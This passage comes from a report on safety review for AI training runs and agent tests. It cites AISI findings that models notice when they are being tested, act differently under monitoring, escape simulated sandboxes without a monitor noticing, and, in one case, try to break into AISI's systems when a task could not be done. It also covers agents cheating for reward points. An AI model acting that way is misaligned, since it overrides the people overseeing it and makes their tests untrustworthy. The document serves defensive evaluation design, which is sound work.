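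AISI paused its riskiest security tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it required before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a review of their design. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have, so better isolation alone would not have shown whether the tests needed that access.

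A chemist can limit the damage an explosive could do by making only ten milligrams, but keeping a machine learning experiment small doesn't give the same protection, because a thief with one copy of a model's weights can run it as often as they like. Misalignment can also pass from one model to another that trains on its outputs, according to research cited by Schreiber and Goldstein. Researchers therefore need to decide, before the run, who may keep the weights and transcripts, since nobody can recall a copy afterwards.

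The most awkward difference is that a model may respond to the test itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The tests differed, so the two figures do not measure a trend. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

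Putting a compound in a calorimeter does not make it more stable, but a model might behave well only during tests. When that is possible, a good result is weak evidence for moving to the next step, because it could occur whether or not the hazard was present. Stop points are more reliable when they depend on evidence that can't be hidden by the model's answers, such as network traffic recorded outside the sandbox.

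Monitoring actions also has limits. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64 percent of the trials, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all trials. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so a strong sandbox helps monitoring as well as containment.

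### The cost of reviewing every run

Most training runs are harmless. For example, a small fine-tune that produces alarming text on an isolated computer hurts nobody. Reviewing every run could take more effort than it is worth. If an organisation starts 2,000 runs a day and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working full-time. Delaying research that is meant to make AI safer also does harm.

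Mylius takes up a similar objection, that STPA involves too much process for a fast-moving company. He describes a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. An earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That effort is worthwhile for a service that runs for years, but five months is far too long for an experiment that lasts a weekend. STPA makes more sense for the systems that all the runs share, such as the sandbox, the monitor and the procedure for stopping work. Each run then needs only a short assessment of what is different about it.

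Tiered review removes most of the remaining demand on staff time. Suppose software can clear 95 percent of the 2,000 daily runs, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the other 100, and two of those also need a two-hour meeting of four people. The total is about 33 person-hours a day, a tenth of the original figure. These shares are invented, and an organisation that works mainly with powerful agents would have to review far more runs.

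The tiers only help if runs are sorted into them correctly. Researchers may call a run routine because they haven't recognised the hazard, and an agent that launches runs may not consider the hazard at all. The software that starts a run should therefore assign the run's tier based on the tools and network access the run will actually have. A run that an agent launches should get no more access than the agent's own run, unless a person approves more.

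The objection is strongest for a student with a small model and no tools, who needs automatic tests and a rule about when to ask for help. It is weakest for agents with internet access, because one failure can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

### An illustrative assessment of an agent in a sandbox

Every detail of this one-page assessment is invented. A university group wants to train an agent to repair faulty programs.

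| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Experiment | Reinforcement learning on an open model with 30 billion weights and 500 stored programs; a repair earns a point if it passes hidden tests |
| Reach | A command line and files in a disposable sandbox; no internet, real accounts or contact with other runs |
| Worst credible harm | The agent gets out and damages someone else's computer |
| Band | 2, because tests found no dangerous hacking ability; change to 3 if a repeat test finds any |
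| Before starting | An outside colleague tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox; two people separately list ways to earn points without repairing anything |
| First scale | 20 programs, eight attempts at each, then one update of the weights; people read all 160 transcripts |
| Next steps | Up to four times as many attempts at each step, after repeating the hacking test and 240 unrelated questions |
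| Stop points | Any attempt to connect outside the sandbox; any point earned by cheating; a fall of more than 0.5 out of 10 on the unrelated questions; any gap in the monitoring records |
| Who stops and restarts | Software or anyone present can stop the run; the PI and the outside colleague must both approve a restart |
| Change triggers | New starting model, reward, data source, tool or network rule; permission for the agent to launch runs |
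| If outsiders are affected | Stop all runs, keep the records and telephone the affected organisation the same day |
| Weights and transcripts | Stay on one restricted machine until the PI and the outside colleague agree to release them |

The size of the first step depends on how much people can read. At three minutes each, 160 transcripts take eight hours. If 5 percent (eight transcripts) contained cheating, a random sample of 40 would miss all of it about 9 percent of the time. Reading all 160 would miss only the cases that people fail to recognise. Later steps are too large to read in full, so the group should read the highest-scoring attempts first, where successful cheating is most likely.

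An attempt to connect outside the sandbox counts as a reason to stop the experiment, even if the sandbox blocks it. AISI gave a model a security task that a setup error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but a group that waited for damage before stopping would have stopped too late.

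The threshold of 0.5 is half the smallest gap that Schreiber and Goldstein found in a model that was misaligned in both runs. It may sometimes be triggered by chance, in which case the group would lose a day. A good score isn't a reason to relax any other stop point, because the model may answer well only when it appears to be under test.

If the agent has earned points by cheating, the group should fix the reward and then restart training from a copy of the agent saved before the cheating began, because training may already have adjusted the weights to make cheating more likely.
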